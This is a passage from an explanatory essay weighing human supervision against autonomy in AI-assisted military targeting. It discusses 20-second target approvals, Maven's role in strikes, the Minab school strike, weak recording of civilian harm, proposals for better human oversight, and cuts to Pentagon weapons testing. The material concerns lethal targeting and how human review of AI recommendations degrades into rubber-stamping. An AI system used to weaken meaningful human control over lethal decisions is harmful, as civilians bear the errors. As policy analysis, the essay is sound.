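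Planned strikes on buildings are different, because commanders can usually decide how quickly to attack. Keating cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven helped the United States strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve all 1,000 in under six hours. Checking each for an hour would have taken 1,000 hours of work, or about 42 people on duty around the clock, which is a large team but a feasible one for a major military.

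*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using AI targeting systems approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. Similar allegations about the Lavender system in Gaza are disputed. Whether or not they are true, an officer who checks only one characteristic will miss errors that don't affect it. Time pressure in planned strikes is therefore a reason to count an army's reviewers before judging how well it supervises its AI, more than it is an argument for autonomy.

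### Learning from past strikes

Officers need to know the results of strikes to learn when to overrule an AI, and developers need the same information to find and correct errors in an autonomous weapon. The campaign group Action on Armed Violence criticizes Britain's defense ministry for failing to record civilian harm (Overton 2026, *Autonomous military targeting*). Without such records, neither officers' supervision nor autonomous weapons can improve much through use. Autonomous weapons have a slight advantage, because developers can test their software on huge numbers of stored images whose contents they know, while officers have time to practice on far fewer.

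Investigators sometimes cannot agree on what happened. Erfan reports that estimates of the number killed at Minab range from about 150 to 175. Nearly nine months after the strike, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining whether it broke the law of war. A tissue sample can usually settle whether a woman has cancer, but whether an attack was lawful can depend on what the attackers knew, what precautions they took and how much harm they expected. Software trained to predict "lawful targets" would learn someone's answers to these questions. This uncertainty favors neither supervised nor autonomous targeting, but it weakens any claim about accuracy made without explaining who decided which strikes were right.

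### Better supervision, better tests of autonomy

Supporters of supervision can reply that most experiments tested a poor form of it, in which people had little practice, feedback or contextual information. An army could ask officers to judge a target before they see the AI's answer, have them check it against a source the AI did not use, and show them how reliable the AI has been in similar places. It could also insert known test cases into their work, as airports do with fictional threats. It could then measure what share of false and valid engagements each officer stops, which are the two rates the veto calculation requires.

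Supervision could also vary with the stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping them when there are too many, and recommends saving individual approval for the cases that matter most. An army might, for example, let software engage drones over open sea while people monitor its overall results, but require careful human approval of any strike near homes.

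These ideas are reasonable, but they may not work. Students in the flight simulator made just as many errors when researchers told them to verify every instruction. Official rules do not guarantee good design either. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's software acquisition process. Pentagon policy calls for human oversight, but the process has no fixed step before the execution phase to verify that the technology makes meaningful oversight possible.

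Supporters of supervision can also object that nobody has publicly shown that autonomy works when civilians are nearby, vehicles are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to deceive the system. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists new types of target, unseen imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the challenges that radar recognition systems must handle. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls for testing under such conditions, and for testing the operator and system together, including how people override the system.

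The Pentagon may struggle to do this testing. Its independent weapons-testing office, DOT&E, acknowledges that it cannot fully test long-range attacks that depend on networks of sensors and weapons. The office's annual report found that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for emerging technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). Hegseth then cut the office's staff by more than half, and it dropped 99 programs from its oversight list, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that these cuts had limited DOT&E's ability to oversee weapons tests, according to a summary by Legis1.

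Supporters of autonomy can answer that missing tests are just as much a problem for supervised weapons. If the software fails in a new city, it will also give the officer wrong recommendations, which the officer may follow. Supporters can also limit their case to simpler settings. Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in controlled airspace, where there is less to confuse the sensors. Designers can also build some benefits of supervision into the machine. After Minab, Palantir changed its Maven software to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. An autonomous weapon could make the same check.

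The best arguments for supervision and for autonomy are therefore partly compatible. Supervision is more useful in a crowded city, where officers may know things the AI does not and few people are lawful targets, while autonomy is more useful against fast missiles far from civilians. But this division is inferred from other fields, and it would be wrong for a city where officers had no independent information, or for airspace where airliners flew close to military aircraft.

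### Responsibility, law and dignity

Some reasons for human control do not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. After his men fired on the wrong location, Ramos told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. A weapon cannot accept blame or answer to a court. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) examines how armed forces can preserve legal accountability and ethical judgment when they use AI. Some opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, even if it chooses correctly.

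A society persuaded by these arguments could keep a person in charge of a system that would be more accurate alone, and tolerate the additional errors for the sake of responsibility or dignity. But the person would need enough time, information and authority to make a real decision, because an officer who can't judge the targets they approve takes the blame without having much control.
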